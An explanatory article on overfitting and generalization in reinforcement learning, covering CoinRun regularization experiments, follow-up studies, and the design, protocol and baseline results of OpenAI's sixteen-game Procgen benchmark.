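Cobbe and colleagues also tried several larger networks. The best, IMPALA-Large, has five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels (separate filter outputs) in each layer. It generalized better than IMPALA-CNN, but enlarging the network further brought diminishing returns and made training much slower.

"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" also considers a simpler way to compare networks, by training them on unlimited levels and seeing which learns fastest. Every level is new in that setting, so an agent can only do well by generalizing. IMPALA-CNN won this comparison too. But a change such as a well-chosen learning rate might speed up training without helping an agent generalize from a limited set of levels, so the paper favors training on a fixed set and testing on new levels.

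These comparisons used the shared set of 500 levels. A set of 16,000 would have left almost no room for improvement. Researchers still use 500 levels. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes training on 500 hard levels as part of the standard protocol for Procgen.

### Remedies borrowed from supervised learning

Cobbe and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce overfitting. They trained IMPALA-CNN agents on the same 500 levels with various changes, running each setting three times. Four of the changes were standard regularization techniques in supervised learning.

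Weights are the adjustable numbers in a network, and an L2 penalty discourages large ones. It adds w times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimizes, so a weight stays large only if it improves the agent's play enough to offset the penalty. The usual rationale is that a network with smaller weights computes a smoother function, which is less able to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. Cobbe and colleagues tested values of w up to 0.00025, and 0.0001 worked best.

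Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal signals to zero during training, so the network can't depend on any single signal, such as one that responds only to one corner of a particular level. Of the dropout probabilities tested, from 0 to 25%, 10% worked best. Agents with dropout took longer to converge, so they trained for 512M timesteps instead of 256M. Dropout and the L2 penalty both noticeably reduced the gap, but the L2 penalty had the larger effect.

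Data augmentation changes the training images without changing the correct response. The CoinRun version was based on Cutout, which masks part of an image. It filled several rectangles of different sizes in each image with random colors. An agent could no longer rely on one detail of the scenery to recognize a level, because that detail might be covered.

Batch normalization rescales a layer's signals using their average and spread across the current batch of images. Because each batch contains different images, the same image produces slightly different signals each time, and this noise has a regularizing effect. The researchers added batch normalization after every convolutional layer and, in tests, replaced the batch statistics with a running average. Augmentation and batch normalization each significantly improved performance on new levels.

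### Random actions and broader policies

The other two changes made the agent's behavior more random. With ε-greedy action selection, the game has probability ε of carrying out a random action instead of the one the agent chose. This pushes the agent off its usual path, and it has to learn what to do from there.

The second method raises the entropy bonus, a standard part of PPO. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

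H = −Σₐ π(a) · ln π(a).

A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0. A policy that picks between two actions has an entropy of about 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if they are equal. PPO adds a multiple of the entropy to the quantity it maximizes, which rewards the agent for acting less predictably. The ordinary CoinRun agents used a multiplier of 0.01, and the experiment tried other values.

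The two methods improved performance on new levels by similar amounts. Cobbe and colleagues report that added randomness helped more than any of the four techniques from supervised learning.

That ranking is less certain than the finding that each method helps. The agents with added randomness trained for 512M timesteps, twice as long as those with an L2 penalty. The extra time didn't help the ordinary agent, which began to overfit after about 200M timesteps and would have scored slightly higher if training had stopped there. But an agent with an L2 penalty might have kept improving. A fair ranking would require training every method equally long or stopping each at its best point.

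Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses its actions, especially if its policy spreads probability over many of them. The agent can draw an action at random according to the policy's probabilities, or it can always take the most probable one. Keshari compared the two rules on the same networks, which had trained on 200 easy levels for only 8M timesteps. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, they averaged 5.72 points when drawing actions at random and 3.57 when taking the most probable one. The latter score was statistically indistinguishable from random play. One plausible reason is that an agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating a mistake that random draws would eventually get it past. A higher entropy bonus keeps the policy's probability spread out, so the bonus's measured benefit could depend on which rule the test uses.

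Augmentation, batch normalization and an L2 penalty together did only slightly better than any one of them alone, which suggests that all three address similar causes of overfitting. The researchers had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other techniques, and they could not explain why.

### Why randomness did less in the mazes

CoinRun's creators and the maze researchers reached different conclusions about randomness because they used different standards. CoinRun's creators tested whether randomness raises the score on new levels, and it did so slightly in the mazes too. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues based their negative verdict mainly on a harder test, the one with random rewards. A method can make an agent somewhat better on new levels without preventing it from memorizing.

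In both studies, the usual amount of randomness in a policy did not prevent overfitting. The maze agents drew their actions at random and had an entropy bonus, yet they memorized random mazes. CoinRun's baseline agents also had an entropy bonus, and they overfit 500 levels. The improvement in CoinRun came from adding more randomness than usual.

Differences between the games probably matter too. A maze agent that is pushed off course can walk back, but in CoinRun a wrong action near an obstacle can end the episode. An agent trained with random actions therefore has an incentive to leave a margin of safety, which is useful on any level. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to be smaller in games that are already very random.

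### How the remedies have held up

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues retested several remedies on the same 500 CoinRun levels in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019). All their agents used augmentation and an L2 penalty. Adding dropout or batch normalization made the agents perform worse on new levels, and batch normalization did the most harm.

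Cobbe and colleagues found that combining all three techniques worked better than using any one alone. Igl and colleagues found that augmentation and the L2 penalty do better without the third, batch normalization. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that batch normalization made the original combination less effective.

Igl and colleagues attribute the harm to a difference between RL and supervised learning. An RL agent produces its own training data, so noise inside its network can cause bad actions that end episodes early, before the agent sees what would have come next. Noise also disturbs the critic, the part of the network that predicts the return from the current position. PPO uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

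A further problem involves the ratio at the center of PPO,

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

which compares the probability of action a in situation s under the current policy with its probability when the agent played. Suppose the agent chose to jump with a probability of 50%. When PPO processes that moment, dropout removes a different set of signals, and the same network now gives jumping a probability of 62%. The ratio is 1.24, although no weight has changed. With the usual limit of 20%, PPO treats the policy as having already moved too far in that direction.

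Random actions imposed by the game avoid this last problem, because the randomness is part of the game and the agent's own probabilities stay free of noise. This may partly explain why random actions worked well in CoinRun while noise inside the network was less reliable.

Igl and colleagues proposed turning the noise off while the agent plays and in the critic. PPO then updates the policy using a mixture of noisy and noise-free calculations. This made dropout less harmful, but still not beneficial. The method worked better with an information bottleneck, which penalizes the network for passing on more detail about the image than it needs to choose an action. The combination, called IBAC-SNI, clearly outperformed augmentation and an L2 penalty alone on new CoinRun levels.

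The gain did not carry over to the full Procgen suite. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 200 easy levels of each of the sixteen games. The table shows the agents' returns as a percentage of ordinary PPO's, averaged over the games.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
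| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Best augmentation for each game, applied directly | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| Best augmentation for each game, with consistency penalties | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| Random choice of augmentation, with consistency penalties | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| Cropping in every game, with consistency penalties | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| Automatic choice of augmentation, with consistency penalties | 118.9 | 139.7 |

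IBAC-SNI did about as well as ordinary PPO on average, but its median across the games was only 86.2%. Augmentation was much more successful, though the choice of transformation mattered. Raileanu and colleagues tried eight, including the colored rectangles from CoinRun. Some transformations change which action is correct. In a CoinRun image flipped left to right, for example, an agent that presses "right" moves away from the coin. Choosing at random among the eight barely helped, while cropping alone achieved most of the possible gain. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that the benefit depends heavily on the transformation.

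Raileanu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of combining augmentation with PPO. The agent chooses an action after seeing the original image, but PPO calculates the new probability from the altered one, which distorts the same ratio that dropout does. In some settings, applying augmentation directly prevented PPO from learning a good policy. They kept the original images for PPO's main calculation, so the ratio stays correct, and added two penalties. One grows when the policy gives different action probabilities for the original and altered images, and the other grows when the critic predicts different returns. The agent thus learns to ignore the alteration.

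Penalties on a network's weights have also remained useful. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) studied how PPO agents respond when the training levels change over time. They trained agents on CoinRun in rounds of 100 levels and changed the conditions between rounds. Networks trained this way can lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. Unlike overfitting, this lowers training scores as well as test scores. Methods that keep pulling the weights toward their initial values consistently reduced the problem across several games. An ordinary L2 penalty, which pulls weights toward zero, also helped in a simple grid game.

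Researchers were still finding gains from this kind of regularization in 2026. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* added a penalty that favors simpler functions to the part of the network that chooses actions. With the penalty, agents trained on 500 hard levels reached higher final scores in the Procgen games *Dodgeball*, *Fruitbot* and *StarPilot*, and learned faster in *Jumper*.

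CoinRun's general finding that techniques from supervised learning can help RL agents generalize has held up, but the ranking of those techniques has not, because it depends on the game, what else the agent uses, and how the technique fits into PPO.

### CoinRun-Platforms

Cobbe and colleagues built two more games to check that overfitting wasn't specific to CoinRun. CoinRun-Platforms has larger levels with several coins scattered across platforms and several moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. An episode ends when the agent collects every coin, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps.

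The agent has to explore the level and sometimes retrace its steps, so it needs to remember where it has been. The researchers therefore added an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to IMPALA-CNN. They trained each agent for 2B timesteps, eight times as long as in CoinRun. The table shows the average return over three runs.

| Training levels | Training levels, return | New levels, return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
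| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

Agents overfit when trained on up to about 4,000 levels. The gap between their scores on training levels and new levels had almost closed by 6,400, but an agent trained on unlimited levels still scored about 40% more on new levels than one trained on 6,400. An agent can therefore play new levels as well as its training levels and still benefit from training on more of them.

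Training returns fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the training set grew to 1,600 levels, as one would expect if the agent was running out of capacity to memorize. They then rose again, and the agent with unlimited levels had the highest training return. This rise is surprising because in supervised learning, a model usually fits its training data less well as the data set grows.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. CoinRun-Platforms has no difficulty setting, but some of its levels are much easier than others by chance. An agent trained on more levels is more likely to learn skills that transfer between them, so what it learns on easy levels helps it with hard ones.

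A small set should contain roughly the same share of easy levels as a large one, so the explanation must depend on the variety of easy levels. An agent with a few dozen easy levels can learn a separate solution to each, but those solutions don't work on other levels. With thousands of easy levels, a general skill is easier to learn. The results fit this account, but the experiment didn't isolate the curriculum's effect. A direct test would remove the easy levels and check whether training returns still rise as the set grows.

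The returns also reflect how fast the agents learned, because training hadn't finished after 2B timesteps. With unlimited levels, an agent needed about 6B timesteps to level off, at an average return of 20. The rise in the table therefore shows that agents with more levels had learned more by 2B timesteps, but those with fewer levels might have caught up on their own training sets if training had continued.

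### RandomMazes

The second game, RandomMazes, is visually much simpler. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, with 500 timesteps to reach the goal. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so in a large maze it has to remember which paths it has tried.

The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method from graph theory. It starts with every cell walled off from the others, then goes through the walls in random order, removing each one only if the cells on either side aren't already connected. When it finishes, exactly one path connects any two cells.

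The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by IMPALA-CNN agents with an LSTM. The training mazes came in all sizes, but the test mazes were all more than 20 cells wide.

| Training levels | Training mazes solved | Large new mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 37.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 49.6 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 67.1 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 79.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 92.3 |
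| 128,000 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 97.8 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels solved 97.8% of the large mazes, so maze size explains very little of the low scores in the table's upper rows. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes scored about 31 points lower. In CoinRun, an IMPALA-CNN agent trained on 8,000 levels came within about two points of its unlimited counterpart, whereas in RandomMazes the gap was still more than five points with 64,000 levels.

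Training scores rose too, from 92.1% with 1,000 mazes to 98.5% with 8,000. The increase is consistent with the explanation for CoinRun-Platforms, because the game has a natural curriculum that ranges from trivial mazes three cells wide to hard ones 25 cells wide.

Visual detail doesn't determine how many levels a game requires, because the plainest of the three games required far more than CoinRun. Shrinking the image also made little difference to the overfitting. One possible cause is the need for memory. Agents with an LSTM learned to play both additional games almost perfectly, given enough levels and time. However, Cobbe and colleagues were unsure how well the LSTM suited these tasks and suggested that another kind of recurrent network might generalize better. CoinRun agents had no LSTM, so comparing the three games can't separate the effect of the game from that of the network.

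## Procgen: sixteen games and a shared protocol

Agents in the CoinRun paper's three games needed very different numbers of training levels, but they also differed in network and training time, so the reason was hard to identify. On December 3, 2019, a year after CoinRun, OpenAI released sixteen games with the same image size and actions, and one recommended way to train and test. If agents overfit more in one of these games than in another, the most likely cause is the game.

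### Why one game was not enough

In the announcement, OpenAI credits CoinRun with helping to quantify generalization but calls it "still only a single environment" that probably doesn't represent all the challenges an RL agent faces. A training method that does well in CoinRun may just suit a game in which running right nearly always helps.

Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, who wrote the Procgen paper, wanted the benchmark to have variety both between games and within each one. The Atari suite has great variety between games but very little within each one, while CoinRun has billions of levels of a single game. A third aim, given in the announcement, was that the games should be convenient to experiment with.

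The variety of games makes researchers' conclusions more general, but the protocol doesn't test whether an agent can apply what it learned in one game to another. Researchers train a separate agent from scratch on each game, then test it on new levels of that game.

Cobbe and colleagues also designed the games to measure sample efficiency, which is how well an agent plays after a given amount of practice. Generating a new level for every episode helps here too, because the agent can't raise its score by memorizing a few levels.

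### The alternatives

Other researchers were building benchmarks for generalization at the same time. Obstacle Tower, also from 2019, is a single 3D game with generated levels, and an agent needs precise control and longer-term planning to do well. Cobbe and colleagues saw some advantages in studying one complex game but chose to build many different games.

The bsuite benchmark consists of simple tasks that each target a few core abilities, such as memory or exploration. Only one task requires visual generalization, and it uses images of handwritten digits. In Procgen, coping with unfamiliar images is a main source of difficulty in all sixteen games.

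RL researchers had taken up Dota and StarCraft, complex strategy games that each have plenty of variety. OpenAI objected that researchers can't iterate on them quickly, and that using more than one such game at a time is even harder.

Procgen also improves on OpenAI's Gym Retro, the system behind the Sonic benchmark. According to OpenAI, its games can run more than four times as fast as Gym Retro's. The code specific to each game is often under 300 lines, so researchers can change a game or write a new one, which is almost impossible with a commercial cartridge.

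### The sixteen games

The table follows the descriptions by Cobbe and colleagues. The last column is blank where they name no older game.

| Game | Task | What the generator varies | Older game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones until you are the biggest | When and where fish appear | |
| BossFight | Dodge a boss ship's fire and shoot it when its shields drop | Boss health, number of rounds, attack sequence, meteors | |
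| CaveFlyer | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets, obstacles, goal | *Asteroids* (movement) |
| Chaser | Collect every orb in a maze full of enemies | Maze, power-up stars, enemies' starting places | *Ms. Pac-Man* |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect every star | Platforms, stars, flying monsters | |
| CoinRun | Run and jump to the coin | Sections, crates, obstacles | |
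| Dodgeball | Hit every enemy with a ball without touching a wall | Walls, number and position of enemies | *Berzerk* (loosely) |
| FruitBot | Pass through gaps in walls, collecting only fruit | Gap sizes, objects, locked gates | |
| Heist | Find colored keys and unlock the way to a gem | Maze, locks, keys | |
| Jumper | Find a carrot with the help of a compass | Terrain, spikes | |
| Leaper | Cross busy roads, then a river on floating logs | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs | *Frogger* |
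| Maze | Lead a mouse to a piece of cheese | Size and layout of the maze | |
| Miner | Dig out diamonds under falling boulders, then leave | Boulders, diamonds, exit | *Boulder Dash* |
| Ninja | Jump between ledges and clear bombs to reach a mushroom | Platforms, bombs | |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones before time runs out | Ship types, times and positions, wooden obstacles | |
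| StarPilot | Dodge and shoot enemies in a scrolling shooter | Type and timing of enemies and obstacles | |

What changes from level to level depends on the game. In Maze and Heist, each level has a new map, so a memorized route through an old one is useless. In BigFish, the water is always open and only the fish differ, so an agent that has learned to judge sizes already has most of the skill it needs for a new level. A training set of 500 levels therefore covers more of the possible situations in some games than in others.

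The generators also choose the artwork and backgrounds, from a larger pool in some games than in others. OpenAI provides options to make the backgrounds plain black and replace the drawings with single-colored rectangles, which researchers can use to test whether an agent has trouble with new layouts or just with new scenery.

Once the seed has fixed a level, nothing else is random, so the same actions always lead to the same result, as in the original Atari games. Cobbe and colleagues note that the seed determines even the seemingly unpredictable movements of the enemies in Chaser. OpenAI's claim that the games are too random for an agent to memorize a winning sequence of actions is right when the supply of levels is unlimited. With 500 training levels, though, an agent could in principle recognize each one from its first image and replay a stored sequence. The protocol relies on unseen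 levels to detect such memorization and does not use sticky actions.

### Building a maze

Maze uses Kruskal's algorithm, as OpenAI's earlier game RandomMazes did. The generator first picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25 squares, with each size equally likely.

The smallest maze, 3×3, is enough to show the method. Walls in this game fill whole squares, so the maze has four open cells at its corners, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. The middle square is always a wall. Each of the other four squares lies between two cells and can become a wall or a passage.

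1. Every cell starts as its own group: {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}.
2. The algorithm puts the four in-between squares in random order, say B–D, A–C, A–B, C–D.
3. B and D are in different groups, so it opens the square between them and merges the groups: {A}, {C}, {B, D}.
4. It opens A–C for the same reason: {A, C}, {B, D}.
5. It opens A–B, which leaves a single group.
6. C and D are now in the same group, so the square between them stays a wall.

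The resulting corridor runs from C up to A, across to B and down to D. As in RandomMazes, exactly one route joins any two cells, so the mouse can always reach the cheese. According to O'Reilly's *Kruskal's (Randomized)*, from a book on programming mazes, the method is largely unbiased and produces very regular mazes.

A 3×3 maze has only four possible layouts, one for each square that can stay closed. A 5×5 maze has 192, a 7×7 maze has 100,352, and the number keeps growing rapidly with size. Since there are at most 23 sizes, at least 4% of all levels are 3×3, and a training set of 500 should contain 20 or more of them. An agent has then almost certainly seen the layout of any 3×3 maze in the test, whatever its seed, so only the larger mazes are likely to test it on a new layout.

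Small mazes don't fill the screen. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a study of agents trained on a modified version of the game, the mazes sit on a 25×25 grid and padding fills the unused part.

Two other games modify the same algorithm. In Chaser, the generator keeps removing walls until no dead ends remain, so a player chased by an enemy always has somewhere to go. In Heist, it adds locks and keys at random while keeping the level solvable.

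### Growing a cave

CaveFlyer and Jumper need rougher terrain, and their generators use cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares that all update at once, each according to the state of its neighbors. The Procgen paper cites a method that Johnson, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Cellular automata for real-time generation of infinite cave levels*, published in 2010 for a game with endless tunnels. It works like this with their settings, which aren't necessarily Procgen's:

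1. Start with a 50×50 grid of open floor and turn a random half of the squares into rock.
2. For each square, count the rocks among its eight neighbors.
3. Make the square rock if the count is at least five, and floor otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

After step 1 the grid is noise. Each square away from the edge has a 93 in 256 chance of having five or more rock neighbors, so the first pass reduces the rock from about 50% of the map to about 36%. It also makes the rock clump together. Two squares side by side share four of their eight neighbors, so they tend to come out the same. A rock standing alone disappears, and a hole surrounded by rock fills in. Johnson and colleagues found that more passes give wider caves on average.

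The seed fixes the initial scatter of rock, so the same seed and settings always give the same cave. Generating a cave took less than half a millisecond on a laptop of the time. This speed matters because the benchmark may build a level for every episode.

Unlike Kruskal's algorithm, this method can leave two parts of a cave unconnected. Johnson and colleagues checked whether neighboring maps connected and dug a tunnel where they didn't. For Jumper, Cobbe and colleagues started the automaton from a maze-like structure instead of pure noise. They also roughened long, flat vertical walls so the player, a bunny, could use the irregular ledges to climb. In both games, the generator normally removes paths that don't lead to the goal, so the agent doesn't have to remember which tunnels it has tried.

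### What the design choices cost

A single processor core can run thousands of timesteps per second, including rendering. A person playing nonstop at the expected 15 timesteps per second would need 154 days to complete the 200M timesteps of a standard training run. The games are small, two-dimensional and drawn at 64 by 64 pixels. Like Atari games, they mostly test whether an agent can spot the important objects and react correctly. They emphasize planning less than Obstacle Tower does.

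Every game has an easy and a hard setting. Training on the easy setting takes about an eighth of the computing, which helps researchers who have limited computing power. Each setting applies to the whole distribution of levels, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that individual levels within each setting vary a lot in difficulty.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) show in *C-Procgen* that this variation can be large enough to make an easy-mode level harder than a hard-mode one. They also object that researchers have little control over the levels they get. Researchers can choose only the mode, and the seed identifies a level without indicating how many lanes or enemies it contains. A researcher who wants to add lanes in Leaper as the agent improves has to edit the code.

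Tan and colleagues' modified version exposes over 200 settings across the sixteen games, such as the player's speed and the number of sections. These settings provide the kind of controlled variation that Kirk and colleagues had asked for, though the modified version slows each timestep by about 10%. Tan and colleagues concede that so many settings make it harder to compare results between studies, and they propose no standard tests. Procgen's switch between two modes is crude, but it means that two papers on "hard Leaper" used the same distribution.

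The generators are designed to make every level solvable, but they don't guarantee it. Cobbe and colleagues believed that over 99% of levels were solvable in each game, but this was wrong for Jumper. OpenAI now reports on the package's page that in about 7% of Jumper levels the player starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot, so the episode ends after one action, nearly always with no reward. A perfect player can therefore average only about 9.3 points out of 10. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies immediately, and a few Miner levels have a diamond or exit that the player can't reach.

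OpenAI has decided not to fix these bugs so that new results remain comparable with published ones. This is sensible for a benchmark, since the Jumper bug lowers every method's score by a similar amount.

All games take the same 15 actions, each a combination of buttons, and return images of the same size, so a researcher can use one network and one training program for the whole suite. This makes some actions redundant. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* counts only five different results of the 15 actions in Maze: moving in one of four directions or standing still. The agent has to learn that many of the actions do the same thing.

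### Memory and exploration, on request

Cobbe and colleagues wanted failures in Procgen to reflect poor generalization as far as possible, so they limited two other well-known difficulties of RL by default.

On the standard Procgen games, a network without memory performs about as well as one that carries information forward. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), for example, agents in Maze could see the entire maze at every timestep and had 500 timesteps to reach the cheese, whereas agents in RandomMazes saw only a small patch.

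The other is exploration, the problem of finding a reward in the first place. Ordinary agents can learn the standard games without extra rewards for trying new things, largely because some levels are easy enough to solve by luck.

Researchers who do want to study these problems can use special modes. The exploration mode covers eight games: CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Leaper, Jumper, Maze, Heist, Climber and Ninja. For each game, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level by hand, and the agent trains on that level alone. A random player is extremely unlikely to reach a reward. Their PPO agent had an average return of 0 in all eight games after 200M timesteps, although PPO does learn when trained on the usual mixture of levels. Because each game has only one level, this mode can't measure generalization.

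Cobbe and colleagues write that six games support the memory mode, but they list seven: CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, Miner, Jumper, Maze and Heist. All seven get a larger world. CaveFlyer and Jumper also keep the misleading paths that the generator normally removes, while Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist show the agent only a small area around itself. These additional changes cover the six games other than CoinRun, so CoinRun may be on the list by mistake.

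### The protocol

The protocol has one version for each difficulty setting, and Cobbe and colleagues use the hard one unless they state otherwise.

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 200M timesteps | 25M timesteps |
| Training levels, to test generalization | 500 | 200 |
| Training levels, to test sample efficiency | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Test levels | Full distribution | Full distribution |
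| Cost of one game | 24 GPU-hours | 3 GPU-hours |
| Cost of all sixteen games | 384 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the type of chip used to train neural networks. On the hard difficulty setting, training on each game also takes about 60 hours of ordinary processor time.

The totals are for a single run of a single method. Three runs of each game, to average out luck, take 1,152 GPU-hours on hard and 144 on easy, or 48 days and six days on one GPU. Testing sample efficiency as well doubles these figures, since the agents have to train again on unlimited levels.

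Cobbe and colleagues admit that 200M timesteps is an arbitrary figure, which they took from Atari research. They apply it to generalization tests only out of habit, since those tests restrict an agent to 500 levels but let it train on them for any length of time.

To measure how performance depends on the number of training levels, the Procgen researchers trained agents on seven training-set sizes in each of the 16 games, with four runs per size. At 24 GPU-hours per run, that comes to about 10,750 GPU-hours. They considered it impractical to repeat this for every new method, so they recommended a single size of 500 levels, close to the point where agents begin to generalize.

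In the code, the lowest seed and the number of levels define a training set. Starting at 0 with 500 levels gives seeds 0 to 499, so researchers who choose the same two numbers train on identical levels. For the test, they set the number of levels to 0, which means no limit. The full distribution includes the training levels, but a test episode will almost never use one.

Researchers following the protocol can still tune a method to the sixteen games themselves, the danger that Whiteson and colleagues had described. A 2020 NeurIPS competition addressed this by adding four games that contestants never saw. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, explain that contestants submitted their training code and the organizers ran it on both the public and the hidden games. The generalization track kept the limit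 of 200 training levels but allowed only 8M timesteps and two hours on one graphics processor per game. The organizers could therefore evaluate 4,805 submissions, which would have been impractical under the hard protocol.

### One score for sixteen games

The games use different point scales, so averaging the raw returns would give the most weight to the games with the highest numbers. Cobbe and colleagues convert each return R to a normalized return first:

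R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_min is a minimum return that an agent can reach without real skill, and R_max is a practical maximum. Each game has its own R_min and R_max for each difficulty setting. The table applies the constants for the hard setting to the returns of a hypothetical agent.

| Game | Floor | Ceiling | Return | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
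| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |
| FruitBot | −0.5 | 27.2 | 19 | 0.70 |
| Maze | 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.50 |

The agent's mean normalized return over these four games is 0.50. Its score of 8 is decent in CoinRun but poor in BigFish. One more point raises the normalized return by 0.2 in CoinRun, but by only 0.025 in BigFish.

The constants also differ between the difficulty settings, so a raw return is hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used. In StarPilot the range is 1.5 to 35 on hard and 2.5 to 64 on easy, so a return of 30 becomes 0.85 on hard and 0.45 on easy.

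Cobbe and colleagues found the floors by training an agent with masked observations. It could still learn which actions tend to earn reward. CoinRun's floor is 5 points on both settings. Since the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, this agent must have finished about half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. Under this formula, an agent that solves 75% of levels scores 0.5.

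A floor based on a blind but trained agent is stricter than one based on random play. Keshari's random player averaged 3.28 points on easy CoinRun levels, a normalized return of −0.34. An agent can therefore learn something and still score below zero. Maze's floor of 4 on hard levels is also high for a blind player, partly because many of the mazes are tiny and an agent with 500 timesteps can find the cheese by chance.

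Cobbe and colleagues set the ceilings in three ways. In eleven games, the highest possible return is obvious from the rules. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, it depends on the level, so they generated many levels and averaged the maximum returns. StarPilot and FruitBot have theoretical limits that no player could be expected to reach, so the researchers used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion timesteps, 40 times the standard amount. They watched this agent play and judged it very close to optimal. A better agent could in principle get a normalized score above 1 in those two games.

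Procgen's summary score is the mean of the sixteen normalized returns. These returns almost always lie between 0 and 1, so there is little need for a median's protection against extreme values. The mean also reflects an improvement in any game, while the median can stay the same when an agent gets better at its worst games.

### A harder CoinRun

CoinRun became one of the sixteen games, but the Procgen version doesn't paint the character's velocity into a corner of each image, as the 2018 version did. OpenAI says this makes the game significantly more difficult. The standard Procgen agent has no other way to get the velocity, since it sees only one image at a time and has no memory.

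CoinRun scores from the 2018 and 2019 papers are not comparable, even though 80% of levels solved in the first looks equivalent to 8.0 points out of 10 in the second. The 2019 agent's observations did not include painted velocity, and it trained for 200M timesteps instead of 256M. An option in the Procgen code restores the painted velocity in some games, but it is off by default.

### The software today

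OpenAI lists the package's status as "Maintenance", meaning users should expect bug fixes and minor updates, but little has changed for years. The latest release, version 0.10.7, dates from January 24, 2022, according to ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. As of May 2026, the code repository had not been archived, and its last update was in March of that year.

The package officially supports only Python 3.7 to 3.10. Cobbe and colleagues' separate code for training the agents is marked "Archive", with no further updates planned. Researchers can also run the games through other software, such as EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel. EnvPool's version is based on Procgen 0.10.7, according to its documentation page *Procgen*.

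## Procgen's release results

Cobbe and colleagues released Procgen with baseline results for other researchers to compare against. Unless noted otherwise, their agents used PPO and the IMPALA-CNN network and trained for 200M timesteps on the hard setting. A weak version of PPO would make the games look harder than they are, so the researchers also ran their code on Atari games, where it achieved competitive scores.

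### How many levels an agent needs

The largest experiment varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets overfit strongly.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that agents in every Procgen game must train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they can generalize, and that they sometimes need as many as 10,000 to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. At around 500 to 1,000 levels, practice on the training levels starts to improve play on new ones. By about 10,000, agents play new levels roughly as well as the ones they trained on, even in the most demanding games. IMPALA-CNN agents had followed a similar course in the 2018 version of CoinRun.

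The first figure doesn't hold for every game. In BossFight, every average score on the paper's chart is between about 8 and 12 points, including on new levels after training on only 100. The maximum is 13, and an agent that can't see the screen scores 0.5, so these agents generalized well from very few levels. This may be because the game has no map to learn, although the generator does vary the boss's health and attacks.

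The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the training method. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, matched PPO's test scores with fewer levels. Their method, mixreg, trains the agent on blends of two images from its recent play, usually from different levels. A blend might be 70% of one image and 30% of the other, and mixreg combines the images' training signals, such as their estimated values, in the same proportions. This encourages the network to change its behavior smoothly from one level to another. In some games, blending only the images brought no improvement.

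### The 500-level baseline

For routine comparisons, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each game, with three runs per game. The agents overfit in most games. Even on the training levels, their normalized return averaged less than 0.6 across the suite.

In some games, the gap was small only because agents did badly on the training levels too. The paper doesn't name these games, but Plunder appears to be one. The scores in the table are rough because they come from the scales of the paper's charts.

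| Game | PPO's training score, 500 levels | PPO's highest score, any number of levels | Practical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | below 8 | about 20 | 30 |
| CaveFlyer | below 5 | about 10 | 13.4 |
| Heist | below 6 | nearly 10 | 10 |
| BigFish | below 15 | 20 to 30 | 40 |

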